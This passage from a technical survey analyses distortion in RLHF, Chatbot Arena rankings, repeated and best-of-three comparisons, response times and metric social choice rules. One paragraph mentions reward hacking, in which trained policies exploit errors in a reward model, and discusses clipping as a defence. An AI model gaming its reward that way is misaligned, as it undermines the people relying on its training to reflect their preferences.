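The proof also depends on an unusual reference policy, which gives the c's a positive probability below e^(−2e^β), or e^(−198) at β = ln 99. The tap example shows why this probability must be so small. The fitted reward of the illustrated guide is about 3 higher than that of the other two responses, which differ from each other by only 0.03. If the pre-trained model can give an illustrated guide at all, RLHF will first use its budget to raise that probability, and rightly so. If the model gives one illustrated guide in a billion responses, RLHF with the same budget reaches an average utility of 0.144 and the best policy reaches 0.195, so the factor is 1.35 instead of 4.8. For RLHF to recommend a plumber 99% of the time, the probability of an illustrated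 guide would have to be below roughly 10^(−180).

### Chains of neighbours, and leaderboards

So far, each annotator has seen two independent draws from μ. If the choice of one response affects the choice of its opponent, RLHF has no finite guarantee at all, even at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a long chain of responses and a population of three equally large groups. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. Each later response takes away all the utility of the group that the previous one served best, and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of that amount. At β = ln 99 the chain begins like this:

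| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| Third | 0.218 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| Fourth | 0.514 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Each response beats the one before it because two groups gain and only one loses, but the average keeps falling. It is 0.200 at the eighth response and approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

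If annotators compare almost only neighbouring responses, the fitted rewards rise with every step, and RLHF returns the last response. Direct comparisons would correct this error, because the first response beats the eighth 63% of the time, but they are too rare to affect the fit. NLHF keeps its guarantee here because it uses each pair's own win rate.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, uses the same fit to rank language models. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the picks and orders the language models by their fitted rewards. In the terms used here, each language model is a response, and its average utility is how useful its answers are to a random user with a random prompt.

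Gölz and colleagues conclude that, when β is large, the top model on such a leaderboard could be about β times less useful than another model on the list. They are more concerned about how the site chooses pairs. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so pairs are not independent draws, and by the chain argument, the possible loss has no upper bound under some ways of choosing pairs. They ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would give more reliable rankings.

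This is a reason to distrust the guarantee, but it is not evidence that any particular ranking is wrong. At β = ln 99, the chain needs roughly 260 responses to lose a factor of ten in utility, and nearly all comparisons must be between neighbouring responses. A leaderboard that also regularly pairs strong models with weak ones does not closely match these conditions. Comparing the top models' direct win rates with those the fit predicts would be a fairly easy way to check a published ranking.

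### When the two distributions match

In the illustrated-guides example, annotators mostly judged responses that the pre-trained model never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the judged responses come from the model's own distribution, so that μ = π_ref. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) and argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF.

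They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between μ and π_ref. For example, B can be log 1000, or about 6.9, if no response is more than a thousand times as likely under one distribution as under the other. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and prove matching upper and lower bounds for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In one range, which they call representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When μ and π_ref are identical, it is of order β, the best possible order.

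This result is consistent with the exponential lower bound. The proof by Gölz and colleagues sets the reference probability of the c's below e^(−2e^β), so the logarithm of the density ratio is exponential in β, and so is an expression like βB. Their theorem allows the mismatch to be arbitrarily large, while Oko and colleagues show how the loss depends on its size.

An easier case gives an idea of why matching helps. Gölz and colleagues mention a method called IPO, which maximises the Borda score itself instead of the fitted reward. Let π̂ be the IPO policy for some KL budget and π* the best policy within that budget. The argument for the 2D(β) bound works for policies as well as for single responses, and gives

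AvgUtil(π*) ≤ D(β) · AvgUtil(π̂) + AvgUtil(μ).

If μ is the reference policy, it lies within the budget, so π̂ must have a Borda score at least as high as μ's, which is 1/2. AvgUtil(μ) is therefore at most D(β) · AvgUtil(π̂), and the distortion is at most 2D(β) for every budget. This last step fails in the example with the illustrated guides. There, a random response from the comparison data has an average utility of 0.94, far more than any policy within the budget can achieve, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

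RLHF is harder to analyse because its fitted reward ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda score but with different gaps between them. Under a KL budget, these gaps determine how the policy distributes probability among the responses. Gölz and colleagues call the size of these gaps a major technical difficulty. Clipping limits the gaps by replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range before the second step of training. This can matter a great deal with finite data, because a response that has won all of its few comparisons would otherwise get an infinite reward.

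*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping among the existing defences against policies that exploit errors in the reward model. But clipping would not help in the illustrated-guide example, where the fitted rewards span only about 3. A cap wide enough to leave those rewards unchanged would also leave the plumber ahead of the text-only guide. Only changing what annotators see or changing the reference policy would help there.

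In the matched case, RLHF guarantees a minimum average utility even without clipping. The RLHF policy multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that rises with the Borda score, so its average score is at least that of the reference policy, which is 1/2. By the linearisation lemma, average utility after training is therefore at least 1/D(β) of the pre-trained model's, or 43% at β = ln 99. In the example with the illustrated guides, average utility fell to 34% of the pre-trained model's.

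Even when the reference policy matches μ, RLHF's worst case at β = ln 99 is at least 3.15, above the optimum. The example with the video placed no KL constraint on the policy, so the reference policy could have been anything, including μ itself. "Order β" also leaves out constant factors, which account for the difference between 2.34 and 3.15, or between 2.34 and 4.69.

### Does training practice meet the condition?

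A developer can satisfy the condition exactly, with B equal to zero, by drawing both responses in each comparison from the pre-trained model and using that model as the reference policy.

Other common choices break it, such as reusing an existing dataset of responses that other models wrote. The log density ratio between two language models adds up over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. If one model makes each token of a 400-token response more likely by a factor of 1.65 on average, the log ratio for the whole response is about 200. At β = ln 99, an expression like βB would then exceed 900, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A ratio of e^200 is mathematically extreme, but it may be quite ordinary for long texts from two different models.

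That calculation may be too pessimistic, because B is a bound over all responses and treats each wording separately. If the two models express the same few answers in different words, and annotators care only about the answers, the relevant ratio is between each answer's total probability under the two models. In the tap example, this would compare the share of illustrated guides under each model, not the probability of one exact text. The theorem as stated does not distinguish answers from wordings, but a reward model that generalises well across paraphrases would in effect do so.

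As training proceeds, the policy begins to give responses unlike those in the original comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends gathering fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the trained policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the data. Fresh comparisons make the reward more accurate for the policy's current responses. But if the developer still penalises distance from the original model, collecting them also moves μ away from π_ref, and B grows. Resetting the reference policy to the current one in each round of data collection would restore the match, but that round's guarantee would then cover only policies near the new reference.

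Prompts can differ as well. The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has separate terms for prompt mismatch and policy mismatch. The distortion results treat one prompt at a time, so they cover only policy mismatch. B therefore does not measure the problem when a developer samples perfectly matched responses to the wrong prompts.

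## What more information from each annotator buys

In the proof of the lower bound D(β), one valuable response ties with many ordinary ones, so comparisons don't distinguish it from them. As the eleven-response example showed, a second answer from each annotator can reveal which response is the valuable one.

Two answers from each annotator are still not always enough to tell which option is better. Consider two populations at β = ln 99. In the first, 18.7% of people have utility 1 for the guide, the rest have utility 0.1 for every note, and all other utilities are zero. In the second, 18.7% have utility 1 for every note, the rest have utility 0.1 for the guide, and all other utilities are again zero. In both, the guide wins half of its comparisons with notes, and when an annotator compares it with notes twice, it wins both times with probability 30.5%. The two populations therefore produce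 the same data, whichever two pairs each annotator sees. But the guide has 2.30 times the average utility of a note in the first population, and the reverse holds in the second. The safest policy gives the guide half the time. As the utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, with the group sizes adjusted to keep the tie, the unavoidable distortion approaches 2D(β)/(1 + D(β)), which is 1.40 at β = ln 99. This holds for every rule, including rules that can pick a Condorcet loser.

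The difficulty is that someone who changes their mind picks each side once. Two answers therefore reveal how often people waver, but not which side the waverers lean towards. A third answer does reveal it. Take the earlier population in which 40% of people prefer a to b by 1 and 60% prefer b to a by 0.34, so that the two responses tie. If everyone compares them three times, the results are:

| Wins for a out of three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
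|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 39.1% | 5.6% | 21.3% | 33.9% |

Most of a's wins are unanimous, while many of b's are two to one. Swapping the names a and b reverses the row, so the developer can now tell which side has the stronger preferences.

### Repeating the same pair

Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeated comparisons a developer needs. They rank language models by average utility, so each model takes the place of a response, and each context, meaning one user with one task, takes the place of an annotator. Each context supplies d comparisons of the same pair of models, with fresh noise every time.

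Let p be a person's chance of picking x over y. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the utility difference as the log-odds divided by β:

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

The developer wants the average of this quantity over the population. A sequence of d answers with w wins for x has probability p^w(1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The data therefore depend on the population only through the first d moments, E[p], E[p²], …, E[p^d], which the developer learns exactly with unlimited annotators.

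The log-odds are not a polynomial, so no finite number of moments fixes their average. A polynomial can come close, though. Let E_d be the smallest worst-case error with which a polynomial of degree d can approximate the utility difference, for p between σ(−β) and σ(β). The developer can estimate the average of the best polynomial, and its sign is correct whenever the true gap in average utility exceeds E_d. In the other direction, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share their first d moments but have average gaps of at least E_d in opposite directions. So E_d is exactly the largest gap that d repeats can leave undecided. Computing it numerically gives:

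| Repeats | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.171 | 0.324 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.241 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.20 |

The first row matches the largest gaps in the populations behind the single-comparison bound. An even-numbered repeat never improves the worst case, because the log-odds curve is antisymmetric about p = 1/2, so only odd powers of p − 1/2 improve the fit.

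For a fixed β, the error shrinks geometrically with d. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank models whose averages differ by at least ε grows as log(1/ε), and that no method can improve on that rate. Their lower bound says that reliable ranking requires

2 · tanh(β/4)^k / (βk) ≤ ε,

where k is the smallest odd number above d.

One of their methods that attains the logarithmic rate is simple to use. If x wins w of a person's d comparisons, the person contributes a score of (1/β)(H_w − H_(d−w)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. This works because the log-odds have the series

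log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

and p^k is just the chance that x wins k times in a row. The expected score equals the first d terms of the series, divided by β. The remaining terms amount to at most 2σ(β)^(d+1)/(β(d + 1)(1 − σ(β))). The factor 1/β rescales every score equally, so the developer can rank by these scores without knowing β.

The paper treats β as a constant, which hides how steeply the number of repeats grows with β. For small ε, each tenfold reduction in ε takes about 2 more repeats at β = 1 with the best polynomial, 8 at β = 4 and 170 at β = 10. With the harmonic scores, it takes about 7, 127 and 51,000. Someone who almost never errs has to answer many times before their few errors show how strong the preference is. In the example with three answers at β = ln 99, the harmonic scores do put a ahead, but only by 0.004, while the true gap is 0.196.

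A more obvious method performs badly. It estimates each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, and averages the results. The estimate for a person whose true difference is 1 can be too low but never too high, which biases the average by an amount of order 1/√d, and adding annotators does not reduce this bias. Aiyer and Shao prove that the method can need on the order of 1/ε² repeats, using a population where just over a third of people have a difference of 1 and the rest have −1/2.

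They also give a randomised method that draws the number of repeats at random for each context. Most contexts get one or two repeats and a few get many, so the method gives later answers more weight to compensate for their rarity. With their settings, the average number of repeats stays below 2.4 at β = 1, 4.8 at β = 4 and 10.7 at β = 10. The method still requires the few long sessions, and the scores get noisier as β rises, so it saves repeats partly by using more contexts.

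### What the experiments found

All the experiments set β = 1. In the synthetic ones, Aiyer and Shao ranked five language models and computed how many repeats each method needs when contexts are unlimited. When the closest two models were 0.02 apart, a single comparison per context was enough. At a gap of 0.015, averaging the clipped estimates took 512 repeats and the harmonic scores took 4. At 0.002, averaging took 24,576 and the harmonic scores took 12. The change between 0.02 and 0.015 agrees with E_1 in the table. By the same table, three repeats with the best polynomial would be enough even at 0.002.

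A second set of experiments used votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Aiyer and Shao grouped the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a score for each of five language models in each cluster, and rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 on average. With the actual mix of prompts, one comparison per context produced the right ranking. Repeated comparisons made a difference only when the mix was moved at least 90% of the way to one chosen to defeat the clipped method, and the harmonic scores then needed four per context. This is evidence that populations that make win rates misleading are rare, although the fit assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same utilities.

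Recovering the full ranking takes many contexts as well as many repeats. On the hardest Arena mix, with 32 repeats in each of 100,000 contexts, the harmonic scores recovered it in 60% of simulations. With a million contexts they did so in 99.95%, but that takes 32 million comparisons. Aiyer and Shao mention that a January 2024 Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were on whatever prompts the users entered.

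### If people repeat their first answer

These results require each repeat to have independent noise. An annotator who sees the same two responses again may remember the earlier choice and repeat it. If everyone does, d answers contain no more information than one, and the lower bound D(β) holds for every d. Each harmonic score is then H_d/β or −H_d/β, so the method ranks the two responses by their win rate.

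If only some annotators copy their first answer, the extra answers can do harm, because the method counts consistency as strength of preference. Suppose that in the example with a and b, only b's supporters remember their first answer and repeat it. Their two-to-one results become unanimous, and the harmonic scores for three answers now put b slightly ahead, although a is worth nearly twice as much.

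A developer can detect complete copying but could not distinguish milder copying from stronger preferences. At β = ln 99, even the people with the strongest preferences should change their answer about 2% of the time when asked the same question twice. If fewer than 2% of annotators did, their two answers could not be independent at that β. Leaving a long gap between showings might help, but a person who misunderstood a response the first time may well misunderstand it again.

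### Different pairs from the same person

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the developer has to ask different questions to learn more from each annotator. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their main results, annotators make no errors, so β is effectively infinite. They also extend these results to noisy choice models such as Bradley-Terry.

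Their results depend on strong assumptions about utility. A known embedding maps each prompt and response together to a vector φ, and a person's utility for the response is the inner product θ · φ, where θ is a unit vector called the person's type. The developer must also be able to find, for any direction q, two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction. The annotator then picks the first response if θ · q is positive.

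Under these assumptions, one comparison per annotator is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Suppose the developer draws q at random, then records q if the annotator picks the first response and zero otherwise. By symmetry, the average recorded vector for a person of type θ points along θ, and its length is the same for everyone because every θ has length 1. Averaging over people therefore gives the average type, which determines the average utility of every response. The number of annotators needed is proportional to the number of dimensions and to 1/ε².

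This is consistent with the lower bound because fixing the length of θ rules out a population in which some people care strongly about everything and others care very little. The assumption therefore supplies the information about strength of preference that the comparisons lack. The second answer instead helps measure how much people differ.

### Goals other than the average

Suppose response x gives everyone a utility of 0.5, while y gives half the population 0.75 and the other half 0.25. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer x because it leaves nobody badly off. Nash welfare, the average of the logarithm of utility, formalises that preference. So does the risk-adjusted welfare that Ge and colleagues use, which is average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation across people.

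One comparison per annotator is not enough for either goal, because it cannot distinguish an even split between strong opposing preferences from universal indifference. The win rate between x and y is 50% in the split population, the same as if everyone had utility 0.5 for both. Halpern and colleagues attribute this point to Ge and colleagues and to Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis. Both papers show it using linear utilities, the second with Bradley-Terry choices.

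Asking each annotator the same question twice can distinguish a population that is indifferent between x and y from one that is split. If the noise in the two answers is independent and β = 4, people in the indifferent population would give the same answer twice 50% of the time, and people in the split population would do so 61% of the time. But the second answer doesn't show which response causes the split. If we subtract 0.25 from both utilities of everyone who prefers y and add 0.25 to both utilities of everyone else, no choice probability changes, but y now gives everyone 0.5 and x becomes the divisive response. Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between a person's two utilities, so however many comparisons we collect, we can't use divisiveness to choose between x and y without an assumption about utility levels.

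The linear model makes such an assumption, because a response whose embedding is zero has utility zero for everyone. Under this assumption, Ge and colleagues prove that two different comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of types. One comparison per annotator gives the share of people on each side of any plane through the origin. These shares determine every odd moment of the distribution, including the average, but they can't distinguish a population split evenly between θ and −θ from one split evenly between any other pair of opposite types. The even moments come from products of two odd terms, which the developer can estimate from the joint distribution of two answers by the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and co-authors also identify the distribution of types from two comparisons, under mild structural conditions.

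Identifying a distribution is much easier than estimating it. The risk-adjusted goal requires only the second moment, and the number of annotators needed to estimate that grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. For the third moment, the bound on the number of annotators grows as the eleventh power of the number of dimensions if each annotator makes two comparisons, but only as the square if each makes three. For a thousand-dimensional embedding, the two-comparison bound is around 10³³ annotators before constants, so asking each person a few more questions is far cheaper than recruiting that many people.

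Calculating Nash welfare can require several moments. If utilities are known to lie between 0.1 and 1, the first four moments determine it to within about 0.03. (The theorem defines r as the lowest utility divided by the highest, but its error bound requires the inverse of that ratio.) Ge and colleagues also consider choosing a set of responses from which each person uses their favourite. Choosing a good set depends on the distribution of types as well as its average.

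### Keeping track of who answered

Pairing a person's answers requires a record that they came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues identify where DPO, which doesn't use that record, goes wrong. For the best single policy, the ratio of its probabilities for two responses reflects the average difference in reward across people. But the DPO loss uses the probability of the observed choices, which depends on more than that average.

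Adding annotator labels to the dataset therefore doesn't help if the developer still pools all the comparisons in one loss. The labels help when the method first uses them to estimate something about each person and then averages. The harmonic scores do this for one pair at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another approach that alternates between guessing each annotator's hidden type and training a policy for each type.

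The benefit depends on how many linked answers each person gives. With two, the developer still cannot avoid a loss of 1.40 in the example with the guide and the notes without assuming more about the population.

### Choosing the best of three

An annotator could instead pick the best of three responses. Even one such answer from each annotator distinguishes the two populations that two pairwise answers could not. If each response's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(βu), the usual extension of Bradley-Terry, 37.9% of the first population would pick the guide over two notes, compared with 36.0% of the second.

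*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result for a more restricted kind of population. It assumes that a randomly drawn person's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, with an unknown mean for each response and unknown correlations between responses. If all the means are equal, each response in a pair wins half the time whatever the correlations are, so pairwise choices cannot reveal them. Best-of-three choices, together with pairwise ones, determine all the means and correlations, up to a constant added to each person's utilities and a common scale.

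In this model, win rates already identify the response with the highest average utility. The difference between two normal utilities is symmetric around its mean, so the response with the higher mean wins a majority of comparisons. Assuming normal utilities therefore excludes the lopsided populations behind the lower bound. Asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses also reveals the relative sizes of the gaps between average utilities, and how liking one response predicts liking another.

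The number of observations needed grows as the square of the number of responses, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best possible rate. Their bound also contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three responses. Three responses have six orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, which makes the bound too large to use for planning a study.

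The measured gains are small outside simulations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each method could predict a person's preference between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On simulated people with strong correlations and equal means, training on best-of-three choices gave 79% accuracy, while training the same model on pairs gave 50%, no better than guessing. On real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, training on best-of-three choices usually improved accuracy over pairs by one to five percentage points. A simpler model that ignores correlations did about as well in nearly every case. The clearest exception was a sushi dataset in which everyone had ranked every item, where the simpler model's accuracy was 66% against 68%.

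Correlations matter more when the system offers several options. For a two-item sushi menu, the simpler model chose fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The model trained on best-of-three choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then found their favourite on the menu.

### Strength ratings and response times

Many annotation forms already ask whether a response is slightly or much better. Ge and colleagues model this as a yes-or-no answer to whether θ · q exceeds a threshold τ. This distinguishes an evenly split population, which reports some strong preferences, from an indifferent one, which reports none. They prove that in the same linear model, for almost every τ, a single graded answer per annotator identifies the entire distribution of types, provided the developer can also control the size of the difference between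 the two embeddings. They do not bound the number of annotators needed. At certain thresholds, the data contain no information about some moments of the distribution, and estimates become unreliable near those thresholds.

Everyone must also use the same threshold. If owners say "much better" for a difference of 0.3 and renters only for 0.6, the developer will underestimate how much renters care. A shared threshold plays the same role as a shared β does for pairwise choices.

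Response times can be recorded without asking annotators to do anything extra. Halpern and colleagues point to recent work by Echenique, Fallah, Jordan and Huang that uses them as a sign of how strong a preference is. This could work because, in the standard drift-diffusion model from psychology, stronger preferences produce faster answers on average. In that model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the evidence drifts towards the preferred response at a rate proportional to the utility difference. Choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

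If everyone has the same thresholds and noise, one timed comparison per annotator is enough to recover differences in average utility, up to a common scale. The developer weights each answer by its time t, with high weights for quick answers and weights close to zero for slow ones. If votes for x count as positive and votes for y as negative, the average weighted vote equals the average drift. (With noise of variance 1 and thresholds at ±a, the weight is g(t)/(a·f(t)), where f is the density of the time at which driftless Brownian motion first reaches ±a, and g is the density of the time at which a three-dimensional Bessel process first reaches a.) The single-comparison bound then no longer applies, however much strengths of preference vary across people.

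Real response times include reading time, which is longer for a full repair guide than for a two-line note. Some people are also more cautious than others, which in this model means their thresholds are further apart. A cautious renter with a strong preference could take as long as a hasty owner with a weak one, and the weights would then understate how much the renter cares.

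## Results that assume rankings, distances or known features

Most research on distortion assumes that each person ranks all the responses without error, which gives the developer much more data per person than a few noisy answers. The guarantees are still often worse than D(β), and researchers can improve them only by assuming more about utilities. Some assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. Others treat a person's dislike of a response as a distance, or the response's utility as a weighted sum of known features. One recent method uses noisy comparisons and assumes that tastes are spread symmetrically around the average.

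### Exact rankings

In the classical setting, each person ranks all m responses by utility, and each person's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Some normalisation is essential because rankings cannot put two people's utilities on a common scale. As Shah points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number leaves that person's ranking unchanged.

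A ranking of four responses settles six comparisons, which sounds far better than one noisy comparison. It can be less useful. Suppose there are three specialised responses to the dripping-tap prompt, each the favourite of a third of the population, and a general message about taps that everybody ranks second. Here are two populations with exactly these rankings, again with β = ln 99 for the noisy comparisons:

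| | Average utility of each specialised response | Average utility of the general message | General message's win rate, exact choices | Win rate, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People value only their favourite, at 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 67% | 34% |
| People value their top two at 1/2 each | 0.167 | 0.5 | 67% | 77% |

Gölz and colleagues explain that exact rankings have high distortion because they record a strong preference and a broken tie in the same way. A person ranks the general message above a useless response whether the message is worth 1/2 to them or almost nothing. With noisy comparisons, people who are nearly indifferent split about evenly between the two responses, so one comparison per person is enough to tell a population that values the message at 1/2 from one that barely values it.

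A developer who has only the rankings risks losing everything by giving the general message, and a factor of 3 by giving a specialised response. The Borda rule picks the general message because that message wins two thirds of its comparisons, more than any other response. In the first population the general message is worth nothing, so Borda's distortion is infinite. With noisy choices, Borda's distortion is at most 2D(β).

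The best deterministic rules guarantee distortion of order m². Anshelevich and colleagues show this for plurality, which picks the response that the most people rank first. At least 1/m of the people rank that response first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no response can average more than 1.

They also sketch an instance on which no deterministic rule does much better. There are twelve responses, and each of the first ten is the favourite of 10% of people. Half the population ranks the eleventh response second, and the other half ranks the twelfth second. If the rule picks the eleventh or twelfth, people may value only their favourites, so its choice has an average utility of zero. If the rule picks one of the ten favourites, that response's supporters may value all twelve equally, at 1/12, while nobody else values it at all.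 Its average utility is then 0.0083. The half of the population that doesn't include these supporters may value its second choice at 1/2, which gives that response an average utility of 0.258, or 31 times as much.

This number can fairly be compared with the bounds for noisy comparisons because utilities that sum to 1 also lie between 0 and 1, so Alipour and Goyal's upper bounds carry over, as they note. With one noisy comparison per person and enough people, the deterministic Copeland rule has a distortion of at most 4.69 at β = ln 99, whereas no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 31 even with 66 exact comparisons per person.

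Randomising reduces the loss to order √m, and Boutilier and colleagues proved that no rule can do better. To see why, suppose there are 100 responses, and ten of them are each the favourite of 10% of the people. Any policy must give at least one of those ten a probability of 10% or less. Suppose this response's supporters value it at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values all 100 responses at 0.01. The response's average value is then 0.109 and the policy's is at most 0.019, so the policy loses a factor of at least 5.7.

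Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, designed the first rule with distortion of order √m. Half the time, the rule picks one of the m responses uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee of k = √m responses from a stable lottery and picks one member at random. The stable lottery ensures that, for any response x, the expected share of people who prefer x to every committee member is at most 1/k.

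Let x* be the best response, A₁ the average utility of a randomly chosen committee member, and A₂ that of a uniformly random response. Anyone who likes some committee member at least as much as x* gets at least u(x*) from the members' combined utility. The others are at most 1/k of the population, and each falls short by at most 1. Since A₂ = 1/m,

k · A₁ ≥ AvgUtil(x*) − 1/k = AvgUtil(x*) − (m/k) · A₂.

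With k = √m, this gives a distortion of at most 2√m, or 20 for 100 responses.

Distortion of order √m is also the best possible from exact rankings when every utility is 0 or 1, because an exact ranking doesn't show which responses a person approves of. With noisy comparisons, as explained earlier, the distortion in that case is 1.

Distortion may be much lower on real rankings than on the worst ones. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) compute the best policy for any given set of rankings. They prove that in the worst case each person values their top r responses at 1/r each and the rest at zero, with r varying between people. These utilities are the corners of the set that fits each person's ranking, and the loss is largest at a corner because, for a fixed benchmark and ratio, it is linear in each person's utilities. They also calculate the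 exact distortion of several randomised rules for up to five responses. The results are well below what the general bounds suggest, and they change which rule is best.

Noise can also reverse which rules have lower distortion when people submit full rankings. Alipour and Goyal study rankings that people build from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to e^(βu). A rule that picks a random person's first choice then has distortion of order m. For example, suppose everyone values one response at 1 and 999 others at 0. A person with β = ln 99 would pick the good response in 99% of pairwise comparisons but rank it first only 9% of the time, because there are so many other responses to choose by mistake.

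The classical setting assumes accurate full rankings and utilities that sum to 1, and neither assumption is convincing for open-ended text. Nobody can rank thousands of responses without error. If utilities sum to 1, a person who loves a repair guide must value it less once the list also contains ten paraphrases of it.

### Distances

Metric distortion replaces the normalisation with the assumption that people and responses are points in an unknown metric space. The distance between a person and a response measures how bad the response is for that person. People rank the nearest response first, again without error. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the average distance under that rule to the lowest possible average distance.

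Shah illustrates the limits with two people and two responses, a and b, at distance 1 from each other. One person prefers a and the other prefers b. If the first person is at a and the second is halfway between a and b, their average distance is 1/4 from a and 3/4 from b. If the first is halfway and the second is at b, these averages are reversed. A rule that always gives one response can therefore have an average distance 3 times that of the better response, and a coin toss between a and b has an expected average distance twice that of the better response.

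Much larger losses are impossible for a majority winner. Suppose at least half of the people prefer a to b, and let δ be the distance between a and b. By the triangle inequality, anyone who prefers a is at least δ/2 away from b, so b's average cost is at least δ/4. Replacing b with a does not hurt the people who prefer a, and it costs the others at most δ each. So

AvgCost(a) ≤ AvgCost(b) + δ/2 ≤ 3 · AvgCost(b).

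The triangle inequality thus excludes people who are happy with either of two very different responses. Suppose an owner finds the guide perfect and the note useless, so they are at distances 0 and 1 from the owner. The guide and the note are then at least 1 apart, so a renter who is indifferent between them must be at least 1/2 away from each, and is therefore dissatisfied with both.

The assumption that costs behave like distances is hard to defend for open-ended text. Many people with a dripping tap would be equally pleased with a good guide or the number of a good plumber. The assumption is more natural when responses differ along a scale, such as political stance, and people want something close to their own position. Whether it holds also depends on where zero lies on the cost scale. If all costs are between 1 and 2, any population satisfies the triangle inequality, because any two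 costs add up to at least 2.

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, defend the framework on other grounds, arguing that a rule with low metric distortion must do well in every metric space that fits the rankings, which suggests that it doesn't behave unreasonably. This is a good reason to study such rules, but the guarantee still requires costs that behave like distances.

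The lowest possible distortion for a deterministic rule is 3, which Plurality Veto attains. Under this rule, a response starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favorite response that still has one, and the last response with a point wins. The Copeland rule has a distortion of 5, and Borda's grows as 2m − 1.

The best distortion factor for randomised rules is unknown, but it lies between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Cai and colleagues proved the upper bound shortly after Shah proved a bound of 2.1441. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced Shah's proofs under his guidance. Cai and colleagues credit that model and the later GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis.

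Their rules generalise the game behind maximal lotteries. One player draws several responses from the policy, the opponent names one, and a random person picks a favourite from all of them. With two draws, finding the equilibrium requires only data on how often each response is the favourite among three, and the distortion is 7/3, or about 2.33. Cai and colleagues prove that no rule limited to such data can do better. With win rates alone, the lowest possible distortion is 3, which maximal lotteries attain. In this setting, replacing exact pairwise choices with exact best-of-three choices therefore lowers the best distortion from 3 to 2.33, and full rankings lower it only a little further.

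The policy may not need to mix many responses. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that mixing two is always enough to bring metric distortion below 3. The general improvement is too small to matter, but the distortion falls to 7/3 if half the population share the same favourite.

### Distances with noisy choices

In *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar let people make errors in this setting. A person at distance d(x) from x and d(y) from y ranks x above y with probability

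d(y)^θ / (d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ),

where a larger θ, like a larger β, means less noise.

In Shah's example, suppose a large population has half its people at b and half at the midpoint between a and b. With exact choices, everybody at the midpoint may break the tie in favour of a, which makes the vote even. With noise, they choose at random, so b wins 75% of comparisons and the developer can see that b is better. At θ = 2, if a response wins half of its comparisons with another, its average distance from people is at most 1.41 times the other's, compared with 3 times under exact choices. A Copeland winner beats every other response either directly or through one intermediate response, so its average distance is at most 1.41², or 2, times that of any other response.

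Noise helps some rules and hurts others:

| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | a constant |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
| Random person's first choice | 3 | at least order √m |

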